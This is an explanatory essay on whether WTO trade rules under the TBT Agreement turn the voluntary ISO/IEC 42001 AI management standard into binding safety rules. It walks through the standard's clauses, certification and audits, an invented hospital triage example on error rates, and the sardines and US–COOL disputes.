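# Whether trade law pushes countries to adopt AI management standards as safety rules

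## AI management standards and the trade rules on standards

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard on how an organisation should manage artificial intelligence. Two private bodies based in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), published it in December 2023. Following it is voluntary. A company that chooses to do so can buy a copy, reorganise its work to match and pay an auditor to confirm the result.

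Some writers on AI governance think international trade law can give standards like this one much wider influence. Peter Cihon made this case early in *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), pointing out that trade rules push governments towards international standards when they regulate. If governments respond by copying international AI standards into their own rules, a committee's document could become a safety rule in dozens of countries without an AI treaty. Parts of this argument are clearly true, but whether all of it holds depends mainly on what the trade rules require of governments and what the standard requires of companies.

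### Who makes international standards

A standard is a document that sets out an agreed way of doing something, such as the dimensions of a shipping container or the format of a JPEG image. ISO's members are national standards bodies, one for each country, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI) for the United Kingdom and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) for the United States. IEC's members are similar national committees. Delegations from these members write the standards, and each country has an equal vote (Fort 2024, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*). Governments may take part, but ISO and IEC are not treaty organisations and cannot order anyone to do anything.

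In 1987 ISO and IEC set up a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1. Its subcommittee for artificial intelligence, SC 42, dates from 2017 and first met in April 2018. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), SC 42 has an American chair, ANSI runs its secretariat, and its working group leaders come from Canada, Ireland, Japan, China and the United States. SC 42 formed an advisory group on a management standard in Tokyo in October 2019, accepted a justification study in April 2020 and approved the project that October. Publication took three more years. Fort regards that sort of pace as a serious weakness in a field that changes as fast as AI, and adds that ISO and IEC normally revise a standard only every five years.

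ISO lists the WTO among SC 42's outside liaison organisations, and a WTO speaker addressed the subcommittee's plenary meeting in Berlin in April 2023.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to set up, run and keep improving an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles, risk process and reviews through which it controls the AI it develops, supplies or uses. Organisations of any size can apply the standard, and an independent body can audit them and certify that they meet it.

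### Voluntary standards and binding regulations

A regulation is mandatory, unlike a standard. If ISO publishes a standard on paint for toys, for example, a toy factory can choose whether to follow it. If a government bans the sale of toys with more than a certain amount of lead in their paint, the factory must comply or stay out of that market. Trade lawyers call the government's rule a technical regulation, which is a mandatory document that sets out the characteristics of products or the processes by which firms make them.

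A voluntary standard becomes binding when the law requires compliance with it. If a legislature requires toy paint to meet the ISO standard, every toy maker in the country must comply. Fort notes that AI standards also become binding if policymakers refer to them in regulation. Without such a reference, a standard stays optional, even when a country publishes it under its own name. BSI sells the AI standard as BS ISO/IEC 42001:2023. In May 2026 Slovenia's standards body, SIST, published *Information technology* (2026) as SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. The prefixes show that ISO and IEC wrote the text, the European standards bodies adopted it as a European standard (EN), and Slovenia adopted it from them. Slovenia's adoption placed no legal duty on its companies.

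### Why trade negotiators favoured common standards

The toy factory also shows why trade officials care about differing product rules. Suppose it exports to twenty countries, each with its own limit for lead and its own laboratory method for measuring it. The factory can test its paint twenty times, run several production lines or give up on the smaller markets. Every extra rule costs money even if each government acted in good faith, and some will have chosen an odd technical requirement to keep foreign toys out. According to the WTO's *Technical barriers to trade*, differing regulations make life difficult for exporters, and arbitrary ones can serve as an excuse for protectionism.

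The WTO, which opened in 1995 and now has more than 160 members, administers the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement). The agreement covers technical regulations, standards, and conformity assessment, meaning the testing, inspection and certification used to determine whether a product meets requirements. In the preamble, member governments credit international standards with making production more efficient and trade easier, and they keep their right to protect health, safety and the environment.

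The treaty's main tool for reconciling these aims is the common standard. If all twenty countries start from the same ISO document on lead in paint, the factory can test once, and no government has to give up protecting children. *Digital trade in the WTO TBT Committee*, a 2023 presentation by WTO legal counsellor Lauro Locks, shows international standards feeding into national standards and regulations through the TBT Agreement, with trade following, and applies the same model to AI. But negotiators designed the arrangement to cut the cost of differing rules, which doesn't ensure that the common rule is strict. Twenty countries could agree on a lax limit for lead, and the exporter would save just as much.

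### The chain of claims

Applied to AI management, the argument that trade law spreads safety rules has five links:

1. ISO and IEC publish an international standard.
2. WTO law gives a country a legal advantage, the trade-law presumption, when its regulation is in accordance with a relevant international standard.
3. National standards bodies publish the international standard as their own.
4. Legislators and regulators refer to that national standard in law, so that companies have to follow it or gain something by following it.
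5. AI systems become safer as a result.

The links depend on different people. Standards committees supply the text and national bodies reprint it, often for reasons that have little to do with treaties, such as the convenience of local exporters. Only a legislature or a regulator can make the text binding. The last link depends on engineering and management inside companies, and trade officials have no say in it. A country could complete the first four links without any change in how its AI systems behave.

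### Two presumptions with similar names

The trade-law presumption in the second link is part of WTO law and helps governments. Suppose Norway limits lead in toy paint and its regulation accords with the relevant ISO standard. If Brazil brings a complaint, the WTO panel starts by presuming that Norway's rule does not create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. The treaty's phrase is "rebuttably presumed", so Brazil may still try to prove the opposite. The presumption does not directly benefit toy makers.

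In European Union law, the presumption of conformity benefits companies. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard in support of a particular EU law. Once the Commission has cited that standard in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows this harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A company that prefers another standard has to show by other means that it complies. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, says in *AI governance and standards* (2025) that standards from ISO and similar organisations "remain voluntary in the European context" unless the European bodies adopt them.

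The Oxford Commission on AI & Good Governance's *Harmonising Artificial Intelligence* (2021), written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, floated the idea of abolishing the distinction between European and international standards organisations. The EU would instead have judged a standards body on criteria such as fair representation and adherence to the WTO's principles for standard-setting. The EU kept the distinction, and when it gave legal effect to a standard on quality management for AI in October 2026, it chose a European text, EN 18286.

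### How the claim entered writing on AI governance

Cihon wrote his report at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre concerned with large risks to humanity. He worried that countries would compete for AI companies by relaxing their rules, and he looked for global institutions that already worked. Standards bodies seemed promising because they had spread cybersecurity and environmental practices to well over a hundred countries. He argued that trade rules, national policy and the practices of multinational companies all help spread nominally voluntary standards around the world.

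He put the trade rule strongly, writing that the TBT Agreement "mandates that WTO member states use international standards" where these exist, are effective and are appropriate. The word "mandates" has a basis in the treaty, which says members "shall use" relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. A different version of the WTO's *Technical barriers to trade* uses milder wording, that the agreement "strongly encourages" members to do so. Neither summary is quite complete. The duty is real, but it begins only when a government decides to regulate, and it requires the government to use the standard as a starting point without having to copy the text.

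Cihon knew this, and listed more limits than many people who have since made the argument. The agreement does not oblige a country to regulate. Few disputes under it had ended successfully, and figures he took from a 2015 WTO brochure suggest that governments rarely litigate: about 25,000 notices of national measures, 473 concerns raised and 6 disputes. Governments may depart from international standards when urgent problems of safety or national security arise. The treaty also covers only standards for products and for processes related to products, which in his view ruled out using it to spread standards on fundamental AI research. Scholars disagreed about whether it applied to purely digital goods. These caveats, some in footnotes, are easy to miss. Cihon's own summary a few pages later is that "WTO rules require consistent use of international product standards globally", and somebody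 who read only that line would expect far more of trade law than the preceding pages support.

The report described trade rules as one pressure among several, rather than as part of a chain in which each step leads to the next, and Cihon put at least as much weight on companies. A multinational that must follow a standard in one large market often follows it everywhere to save administrative costs, then lobbies other governments to impose the same burden on its competitors. He gave the example of DuPont, an American chemical company that pressed for a global ban on ozone-depleting chemicals after the United States had regulated them. Cihon advised AI researchers to put their effort into SC 42 rather than the engineers' association IEEE, partly because nobody had tested whether WTO rules applied to IEEE's standards. SC 42 had no management standard at the time, and its main work on trustworthiness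 consisted of three draft technical reports.

The idea then spread among people with different aims. A forum post, *Supporting global coordination in AI development*, made the case for standards to readers in the AI safety community who had probably never considered them. In July 2019 Cihon (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, told the United Nations University's audience that standards were a first step towards "guardrails" in the competition over AI. A few months later *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) included his work among the proposals for governing AI without a single world institution.

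Trade specialists reached a similar conclusion. *Trade Rules for Industry 4.0* (2021), a chapter in a book on AI and international economic law, argues that the TBT Agreement would matter even more as governments began to regulate connected and automated products, because common standards would prevent needless differences between national rules. By 2024 this view was close to conventional wisdom in policy circles. At a roundtable described by Brookings (2024), more than 40% of participants chose international AI standards, out of six possible channels, as the one where countries most needed to cooperate. The ICC paper, published a year later, makes a similar argument from a business perspective. It calls ISO/IEC 42001 the "cornerstone" of the market's AI governance standards, encourages governments to refer to international standards in legislation, and bases its argument on the cost of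 differing national requirements.

Safety researchers wanted guardrails, and exporters wanted one set of paperwork. A single standard can serve both, provided it contains guardrails.

### Safety requirements and certified processes

The limit on lead in toy paint is a substantive safety requirement, meaning that it sets what the product must or must not do, or a test result it must reach. An inspector can check whether a toy meets the limit by sending a paint sample to a laboratory, without assessing how well the factory is run.

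Now suppose the same factory holds a certificate for ISO 9001, the widely used standard for quality management. The auditor checked whether the factory has a quality policy, trains its staff, keeps records, deals with complaints and corrects its mistakes. ISO 9001 sets no limit for lead. A well-run factory will probably learn the legal limit and keep to it, so the certificate is some indirect evidence about the toys. In a country with no lead limit, a certified factory could consistently make toys that contain lead.

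Writers on AI standards make much the same distinction. Cihon separated standards for products from standards for management processes. Fort uses a finer classification that separates "process and management" standards from those for measurement, product testing and performance. Fort also gives safety thresholds for the most capable AI models as an example of what countries might standardise together. Such a threshold would work like the lead limit, because a model that scored above a set level on a test for some dangerous ability would fail however conscientious its developer was.

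There is a fair argument for starting with processes, because a requirement to look for risks, record them and assign somebody to deal with them can apply long before anyone agrees on a number. Scientists know how to measure lead and what it does to children, but for many AI risks nobody has yet settled on the right test, let alone the right score. Fort therefore asks of any proposed standard whether the science is mature enough to support it. It is less clear how much process requirements achieve. Cihon's example was ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, which by 2017 had more than 360,000 certifications in 171 countries, some costing over $100,000 per facility. He credited it with spreading better practices among middling firms, but thought it had obviously not solved the larger environmental problems.

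ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, like ISO 9001 and ISO 14001. Auditors who certify a company against it check how the company assesses and manages the risks of its AI systems. The standard sets no score that those systems must reach.

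## What ISO/IEC 42001 requires and what a certificate shows

The management system requirements in ISO/IEC 42001, Clauses 4 to 10, take up only about a dozen pages. They follow a template common to ISO's management system standards, and much of the wording is not specific to AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024), which reproduces ISO's text unchanged, states in its introduction that it "avoids specific guidance on management processes". Organisations can draw on other standards and their own experience to fill the gaps.

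### The requirements, clause by clause

Suppose a hospital uses an AI model for triage, sorting emergency patients into urgent and non-urgent cases. Under clause 4, the hospital first has to describe its situation. Its managers record what the model is for and what role the hospital plays, since a hospital that buys a model has less control over it than the company that built it. They identify everyone with a stake in the system, such as patients, doctors and regulators, and decide which of these people's requirements the management system will address. They also have to decide whether climate change is a relevant issue. Then they set the scope of the management system. According to ISO (2023), the organisation determines these boundaries itself, so the hospital could include the triage model and leave out the software that reads its X-rays.

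Clause 5 makes senior managers responsible for the AI management system. They must adopt an AI policy that suits the organisation's purpose, provides a framework for setting objectives, and commits the organisation to meeting applicable requirements and improving the system. They must also assign responsibility for keeping the system in line with the standard and for reporting to them on its performance. Clause 5 does not require the organisation to rule out any particular use of AI.

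Clause 6, on planning, contains most of the substantive requirements. The hospital must set risk criteria, which are its rules for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then works out what could go wrong, how serious the consequences would be for the hospital, for individuals and for society, and, where applicable, how likely they are. It compares the results with its criteria and decides which risks to deal with first. Repeated assessments must produce consistent and comparable results. But the hospital writes the criteria, and the standard sets no minimum for them.

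Next the hospital decides how to treat each risk. It chooses the measures it needs, called controls, checks them against the list in Annex A of the standard to see whether it has missed any, and writes a treatment plan. A designated manager must approve the plan and accept the residual risk, the risk that remains once the controls are in place. The standard sets no limit on residual risk either.

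Clause 6 also requires an impact assessment. The hospital must examine how the model's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies, document the results and consider them in the risk assessment. This is one of the more demanding parts of the standard, because the hospital must look beyond its own legal and financial exposure. The hospital may share the results with outsiders where appropriate, but does not have to.

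Clause 7 covers resources, staff competence and records, and clause 8 requires the hospital to carry out what it planned. It must repeat its risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes. It must also verify that each risk treatment works and revise any that does not.

Clause 9 requires the hospital to decide what to measure, when, and how, using methods that give valid results. The hospital must also audit itself at planned intervals, and its top managers must review the findings along with trends in past failures and monitoring results.

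Clause 10 covers nonconformities, which are failures to meet a requirement of the standard or of the hospital's own rules. The hospital has to correct the failure, deal with its consequences, look for the cause, find out whether similar failures exist elsewhere, and later check that the remedy worked. Under this definition, the model may wrongly send a patient to the back of the queue and cause serious harm without any nonconformity, if the mistake falls within the error rate that the hospital decided to accept.

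### The controls in Annex A

A count of the table in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition confirms the commonly cited figure of 38 controls in Annex A. Nine concern the life cycle of an AI system, from design to event logs. Five concern data, and another five concern the resources that go into a system, such as computing power and staff. Assessing impacts and informing outsiders have four controls each. Policies, the use of AI, and suppliers and customers have three each, and internal organisation has two.

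Most of the 38 controls require the organisation to define, document or assess something. A few apply more directly to the AI system itself. The organisation must make sure that its data meet the quality requirements it has defined, that "appropriate requirements" are in place and met before deployment, and that people use the system as intended. It must also keep event logs at least while the system is in use. None of the controls sets a numerical threshold that an AI system must meet.

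Annex B, which gives guidance on applying the controls, mentions error rates. Its guidance on testing suggests that an evaluation plan could include "acceptable error rates", and its guidance on monitoring advises organisations to consider what experts recommend and how well people did the job without AI. The organisation picks the figure in both cases. If a system cannot meet the organisation's criteria, the organisation should reconsider or manage the shortcomings, which may include reconsidering the performance requirement.

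An organisation also does not have to use all 38 controls. It lists the controls it considers necessary in a document called a statement of applicability, which justifies each inclusion and exclusion. Good reasons for leaving a control out include that the risk assessment showed no need for it and that no outside rule requires it. Our hospital might leave out the control on preparing training data because it bought a finished model. But an auditor can reject a poor justification. If the hospital dropped the control on monitoring because nobody had time for it, the auditor could object by pointing to the hospital's own risk assessment.

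Some organisations apply all the Annex A controls. The firm StackAware did so to support its decisions about the risks of using OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to an account published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. It accepted a small risk that OpenAI might act in a way StackAware could not prevent. It passed on some of the risk of copyright lawsuits by relying on OpenAI's promise to indemnify its customers. To keep sensitive information out of future models, it required staff to opt out, wherever possible, of letting AI companies train on their inputs. All these decisions concerned how StackAware handled the risks, and ChatGPT itself did not change.

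### Audits, certificates and accreditation

The auditor who confirms that a company follows ISO/IEC 42001 works for a certification body, usually a private firm. Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* (2025) explains that the standard does not cover certification arrangements, and lists the documents a company should expect to have on file, including the AI policy, the risk assessment and treatment plan, the statement of applicability, impact assessments, competence records, event logs and the results of internal audits and management reviews. The auditor works mainly from these documents.

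The general rules for such audits come from another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. According to IAS (2021), an American accreditation body, the certification body first audits the organisation in two stages and decides whether to grant a certificate, which lasts three years. The certification body returns for surveillance audits in the first and second years and for a full recertification audit in the third. In *The Three-Year ISO Certification Cycle*, the certification firm Amtivo tells customers that stage one looks at whether they are meeting "the targets you have set for your company". Stage two tests whether the management system works in practice.

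Nineteen months after ISO/IEC 42001 came out, ISO (2025) published a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, with extra rules for the firms that certify against the earlier one. It sets minimum requirements for auditors, who need a university-level education or the equivalent, at least four years of work in information technology or data protection, at least one year related to AI systems, and 24 hours of training. They must also have spent ten days on audits, or completed three audits of management systems, in the previous five years. An audit team must collectively know all the Annex A controls and the law on AI. Team leaders should have taken part in three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but until the end of 2027 three audits of information security management will do instead.

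Other rules protect the auditor's independence. A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, carry out their internal audits or recommend specific solutions to their problems, and it may not outsource the certification work. It also needs insurance or similar cover, in proportion to its clients' turnover, for damage caused by neglecting its duties. ISO makes clear that this is not product liability cover, so it does not automatically pay if a certified client's model injures someone.

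Auditors may not see all of a client's confidential material, such as source code or raw data. Before the audit, the certification body asks whether the client will withhold any of it. If the body concludes that it cannot do a proper audit without the withheld material, the audit has to wait until the client grants access. Otherwise, the audit goes ahead. The length of an audit depends largely on headcount. In a late draft of ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), the calculation starts from the number of people involved in the client's AI work and is then adjusted for other factors.

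A certificate's reliability depends on the firm that issues it, and accreditation is meant to ensure that these firms are competent. An accreditation body in each country checks them, and BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) presents its rules for certification bodies as the specific competence criteria that a new market needs. BSI also runs a certification business. BSI (2026) announced in March that it was the first certifier to hold accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from all three of the American, British and Dutch bodies. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another under ISO/IEC 17011. According to IAF (2026), a new organisation called Global Accreditation Cooperation is taking over the international side of this work, which lets a buyer in one country rely on a certificate from another.

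Each layer in this chain checks the competence of the layer below. At the bottom, the auditor checks the hospital's management system. No layer measures the triage model against a common performance standard.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability that the auditor relied on, so a buyer can ask which controls the company left out. It must also state that it does not authorise the company to label its products, processes or services as certified. A software company can therefore advertise that its AI management system is certified, but it cannot label its triage model "ISO/IEC 42001 certified".

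### Two hospitals with different error rates

In an invented example, two hospitals each see 50,000 emergency patients a year, of whom 5,000 need urgent care. One uses a triage model that misses 2% of urgent cases, and the other uses a model that misses 20%. The second hospital's choice is more plausible if its model raises far fewer false alarms and its nurses missed 30% of urgent cases before the hospital bought it.

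| | The 2% hospital | The 20% hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients missed each year | 100 | 1,000 |
| Non-urgent patients marked urgent | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Highest miss rate the hospital accepts | 3% | 25% |
| Treatment of the remaining risk | Monthly review of missed cases | Monthly review, and nurses recheck waiting patients |
| Management has accepted the residual risk | Yes | Yes |

An auditor would check whether each hospital set and explained its risk criteria, considered the consequences for patients as well as for itself, and tested the model on patients like its own. The auditor would also check whether each hospital still measures the miss rate and whether a manager with the proper authority has signed the treatment plan. At the 20% hospital, the auditor would also want evidence that the nurses' rechecks work. If the plan is based on nurses catching 500 of the 1,000 missed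 patients, and the records show that they catch 50, the hospital has to revise its plan.

Suppose the hospital whose model misses 20% of urgent patients had tested it on only ten. The model would have had about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of catching all ten. If it did, the hospital could report a perfect score in good faith. Because the standard requires methods that give valid results, an auditor with enough technical knowledge should reject that test.

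The choice of measure can also flatter a model. The guidance in Annex B mentions the F1 score as a measure an organisation might choose. It combines missed cases and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × correct alarms ÷ (2 × correct alarms + false alarms + missed cases)

The 2% hospital's model raises 4,900 correct alarms, so its F1 score is 9,800 ÷ 18,900, or about 0.52. The 20% hospital's model raises 4,000, so its score is 8,000 ÷ 10,000, or 0.80. The second model scores much higher despite missing ten times as many urgent patients, because F1 counts a false alarm as heavily as a missed emergency. The guidance expects the organisation to weigh the two kinds of error before it picks a measure. A hospital that did so seriously would probably pick a different measure for triage, but it could choose F1 without breaking a rule if it documented its reasons.

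Both hospitals could therefore get a certificate. The auditor can question the 25% limit, and under ISO/IEC 42006 the audit team should know good practice in the client's sector. But if the hospital has followed its own process and can justify the limit, ISO/IEC 42001 contains no figure that the auditor could use to overrule it.

The safer hospital might even do worse in the audit. If the hospital with the 2% miss rate had set itself a limit of 1%, put the model into use anyway and kept no record of how it dealt with the shortfall, it would have failed to follow its own release criteria. The auditor would then have grounds to record a nonconformity, while the hospital with the 20% miss rate would pass.

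The answer changes if the law sets a limit. If the country capped missed urgent cases at 5%, the hospital that misses 20% would be breaking the law. The standard requires the hospital's AI policy to include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, and the auditors, who have to know the legal obligations, should notice the breach. The safety requirement would then come from the legislature, and the management standard would help the hospital meet it.

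### Are good procedures safety requirements?

Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 can reply that this comparison is unfair, because the 20% hospital might not have known its miss rate before it followed the standard. Now it has to measure and record the rate, and a manager has to accept it in writing. That is a real change because somebody is now accountable for it. Many managers who would tolerate an unknown risk would not sign a document accepting 1,000 missed patients.

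The reply is stronger for systems whose performance changes over time. Suppose a nearby clinic closes and the first hospital starts receiving a different group of patients, which raises its miss rate from 2% to 20%. The hospital sees about 417 urgent patients a month, so its monthly review would show missed cases rising from about 8 to about 83, and it would have to investigate and act. A hospital with no monitoring might use the system for years without noticing. No test before purchase could have caught this problem, and a legal limit on the miss rate would not help much if nobody tracked missed cases.

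But the size of this benefit depends on the limit the hospital chose. The other hospital monitors equally well, but its limit is 25%, so it can miss 104 urgent patients a month before it breaches its own criterion. The same 83 missed patients would give it no reason to react.

In *AI Certification*, Susanne Kuch and Raoul Kirmes, who work for Germany's national accreditation body, distinguish certifying a management system from certifying a product. Product certification assesses the AI system itself against specified requirements through inspections, audits and sometimes laboratory tests. They would like to see more of it, but it lacks agreed thresholds, for instance for bias in a dataset or for a model's robustness, meaning how well it keeps working on unfamiliar or disturbed inputs. For complex models whose behaviour is hard to predict, they conclude that management certificates are "the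 only trust anchor available", because good management can at least control where a model operates, what goes into it and, to some degree, what comes out.

This is a good argument for ISO/IEC 42001 where nobody knows how to test for the harm. It is weaker for triage because, even if the model is a black box, a hospital can look up which patients turned out to need urgent care and count the ones it missed. There is no agreement on how many missed patients are too many, and a management standard does not set that limit.

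The duties to assess risks, keep records and correct failures are a kind of safety requirement, because a company can break them, an auditor can detect the breach, and patients may be better off when the company complies. But they differ from substantive safety requirements, such as the limit on lead in toy paint. How much they reduce accidents is an empirical question.

### Other ISO and IEC documents on AI

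ISO/IEC 42001 refers readers to a family of more technical documents, some of which deal much more directly with how AI systems behave. If one of them included a pass mark, a government could cite it alongside the management standard.

| Document | Subject | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894 | AI risk management | Guidance |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | AI impact assessment | Guidance |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Robustness of neural networks | Background information |
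| ISO/IEC 5259-2 | Measures of data quality | Measures, and recommendations on reporting them |
| ISO/IEC 5259-3 | Management of data quality | Requirements for the organisation's process |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Performance of classification models | Methods of measurement |
| ISO document on AI in road vehicles (2024) | Safety of AI in vehicles | Safety properties to support a manufacturer's case |

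None of them fixes a pass mark for AI systems in general.

ISO/IEC 23894 explains how to manage the risks of AI, and ISO describes it as guidance that any organisation can customise to its own context. ISO/IEC 42005 gives similar guidance on impact assessments. The American standards agency NIST compared ISO/IEC 42005 with its own framework for managing AI risk and found clauses that correspond to tracking risks and gathering feedback, but listed none for prioritising risks or responding to them. ISO/IEC 42005 can help the 20% hospital describe what happens to its 1,000 missed patients, but other parts of the hospital's management decide what to do for them.

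On robustness, ISO/IEC 42001 refers to ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a technical report (TR). ISO technical reports provide information but set no requirements.

The 5259 series on data quality goes further. Gostinfo's *ГОСТ Р 71484.2-2024* (2024), the catalogue entry for Russia's national version of Part 2, lists a model of data quality, ways to measure it and recommendations for reporting the results. A separate entry, Gostinfo's *ГОСТ Р 71484.3-2024* (2024), covers Part 3, which does set requirements for how an organisation manages its data, including roles, responsibilities and a data quality plan. The hospital can use the measures to find out how complete or accurate its patient records are, but it still has to decide how complete they need to be. The definition of data quality that ISO/IEC 42001 takes from this series is that the data meet "the organization's data requirements for a specific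 context". The same dataset could therefore be of high quality for one company and of low quality for its competitor.

ISO/IEC TS 4213 describes how to measure the performance of models that sort things into categories, such as triage models. ISO/IEC 42001 cites it in the example about the F1 score, where the organisation sets the value its system should reach. Without a common method of measurement, two hospitals could report miss rates that nobody can compare. A regulator who wanted to set a limit would also naturally start with such a method.

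The document on road vehicles is the closest of these to a safety rule. ISO says it sets out properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to build a convincing case for "the absence of unreasonable risk". That is a claim about the vehicle, so a manufacturer with perfect paperwork could still fail to establish it. But the manufacturer makes the case, and people can easily disagree about which risks are "unreasonable".

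The lack of general pass marks makes sense, because a model that is wrong 2% of the time may be fine for recommending films but intolerable for steering a car. Pass marks have to come from particular sectors, and people in the certification business have reached the same conclusion. IAF (2025), the international forum of accreditation bodies, published a report on how the Standards Council of Canada accredited its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, using a draft of ISO/IEC 42006 because the final version was not ready. A key lesson was that ISO/IEC 42001 is "intentionally general" and that in higher-risk settings it needs a companion scheme with "testable criteria and sampling rules". The report cited food safety and supply-chain tracking of timber as examples to follow.

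Under ISO/IEC 42006, a firm that certifies products can count an existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate towards its assessment and avoid repeating the work. A product certification scheme for emergency departments might cap the share of urgent cases a model misses at 5%, measured in the same way at every hospital. A hospital with a 2% miss rate would pass, while one with a 20% miss rate would have to find a better model or stop using the one it has.

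## How WTO law favours international standards

The TBT Agreement lets each government decide whether to regulate, as Cihon noted. Its duty to use international standards applies only where "technical regulations are required", so an ISO limit on lead in toy paint places no obligation on Norway until Norway decides to limit it.

Parts of the agreement even push towards less regulation. Under Article 2.3, members must drop a regulation when the reasons for it disappear, or when they could achieve the same aim with less restriction on trade. No article requires a government to fill a gap in its rules or tighten a limit that is too lax.

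Governments bring WTO disputes when a foreign rule hurts their exporters. Rules laxer than the international standard seldom do, so complaints tend to be about stricter ones. Suppose ISO's limit is 90 milligrams of lead per kilogram of paint. If Norway allows 200, a Brazilian factory that meets the ISO limit can sell there without changing its paint, and Brazil has nothing to complain about. If Norway allows only 40, the factory has to change its paint, and Brazil may well object.

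Once a government does regulate, international standards affect it in three ways. It must start from the relevant standard. If its regulation ends up in accordance with that standard, the trade-law presumption protects it. If the regulation departs from the standard and could significantly affect trade, the government has extra paperwork. These rules apply under different conditions, so one can easily apply without the others.

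### The duty to start from the standard

Under the general rule in Article 2.2, technical regulations must not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a "legitimate objective", taking into account the risks of not achieving it. The article lists national security, the prevention of deceptive practices, and the protection of human health or safety, animal or plant life or health, and the environment. Other objectives can also qualify, because the list is introduced with "inter alia" (among other things).

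Article 2.4 also requires members to use relevant international standards, or their relevant parts, "as a basis for" their regulations where such standards exist or are about to be finished. Members may depart from a standard that would be "an ineffective or inappropriate means" of reaching a legitimate objective. The treaty's examples of valid reasons are fundamental climatic or geographical factors and fundamental technological problems.

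The leading case on these words concerned tinned sardines. In 1989 the European Communities, now the EU, reserved the name "sardines" on tins for a single species, *Sardina pilchardus*, which lives mostly in European waters. Peru exports a Pacific relative, *Sardinops sagax*. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which writes food standards for two United Nations agencies, had a standard that covered the European species and twenty others. It let sellers call the others "X sardines", where X could be a country, a geographic area, the species or its common name. The standard therefore allowed Peru's fish to be sold as "Peruvian sardines", but EU law banned that name.

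The EU argued that it had used the standard, because the standard also reserved the plain name "sardines" for *Sardina pilchardus*, and that a "rational relationship" between the standard and the regulation was enough. In September 2002 the Appellate Body, the WTO's standing appeal tribunal, disagreed. It took the word "basis" to imply "a very strong and very close relationship". It declined to define that relationship in general, but held that, at a minimum, a regulation cannot contradict the standard it is based on. It also held that a government cannot choose among the relevant parts of a standard. The EU lost the point because it had used the passage on its own species and ignored the one on other species.

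The Appellate Body also rejected two other defences. The EU's regulation was older than the WTO, but the duty covered it because the EU was still applying it. The EU also claimed that only standards adopted by consensus count. The judges found that the treaty's negotiators had borrowed from an ISO/IEC definition that mentions consensus but had left that word out, and concluded that the omission was deliberate.

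The Appellate Body's ruling on the burden of proof was more favourable to regulators. The panel had required the EU to prove that the Codex standard was ineffective or inappropriate. The Appellate Body reversed this and required Peru to prove that the EU had not used the standard as a basis for its regulation. Peru also had to prove that the standard was an effective and appropriate means of achieving the EU's aims, which were market transparency, consumer protection and fair competition. The panel had reasoned that a complainant is in no position to spell out a foreign regulator's aims. The Appellate Body answered that Article 2.5 obliges a government to explain its regulation on request, and that every member must run an enquiry point for such questions.

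Peru showed that the Codex standard was an effective and appropriate way to meet the EU's aims. The EU had argued that European consumers understand "sardines" to mean only *Sardina pilchardus*. The panel accepted that the Codex standard would mislead consumers if this were true, but found that the evidence did not establish it for most EU countries. In 2003 the EU settled with Peru and changed its regulation to allow other species to be sold as "sardines" followed by their scientific name.

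A government must therefore do more than consider the standard, but it need not copy it. In an earlier dispute over hormones in beef, the Appellate Body had decided that "based on" does not mean "conform to", and it relied on that reasoning here. A government seems free to add rules on matters that the standard leaves open, as long as they do not contradict it.

### When a standard does not suit the aim

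*US–COOL*, a dispute over country-of-origin labelling for meat, shows that the exception can leave more room than the sardines case suggests. American law required shops to tell customers in which countries the animals used for beef and pork were born, raised and slaughtered. Canada and Mexico sold many live animals to American meat companies. These companies now had to keep imported animals separate from American ones, and some found it simpler to buy fewer imports.

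Mexico pointed to another Codex standard, on the labelling of prepackaged food. Under that standard, if processing in a second country changes the nature of a food, the second country counts as its origin. Beef from a Mexican-born steer slaughtered in Texas would therefore be labelled American. In 2011 the panel found the standard ineffective and inappropriate for the United States' purpose. Labels that followed it would not show shoppers where the steer was born, so the United States had no duty to use it.

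Whether a standard fits depends largely on the aim a government chooses. If the American aim had been to tell shoppers where the last major processing took place, the Codex standard would have suited it. The Appellate Body had accepted in the sardines case that each member sets the objectives of its own regulations. A panel still examines whether the objective is legitimate and tests factual claims, as one did with the EU's claims about its shoppers. But a government has a good defence if it can show from the text of the standard that the standard doesn't suit its aim.

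The United States still lost the meat case because its rules discriminated against imported livestock, which Article 2.1 forbids. Canada and Mexico won permission for trade retaliation worth about a billion US dollars a year, and Congress repealed the labelling requirement for beef and pork in December 2015, seven years after the complaint.

A country that wants more protection than the standard gives can point to the preamble, which lets each member protect health and the environment "at the levels it considers appropriate". But Article 2.4 does not include a high level of protection among its examples of reasons to depart from a standard, while the treaty's separate code for standards bodies does. If Norway set its limit for lead at 40 milligrams, a lawyer for Brazil could argue that the negotiators left that reason out of Article 2.4 on purpose.

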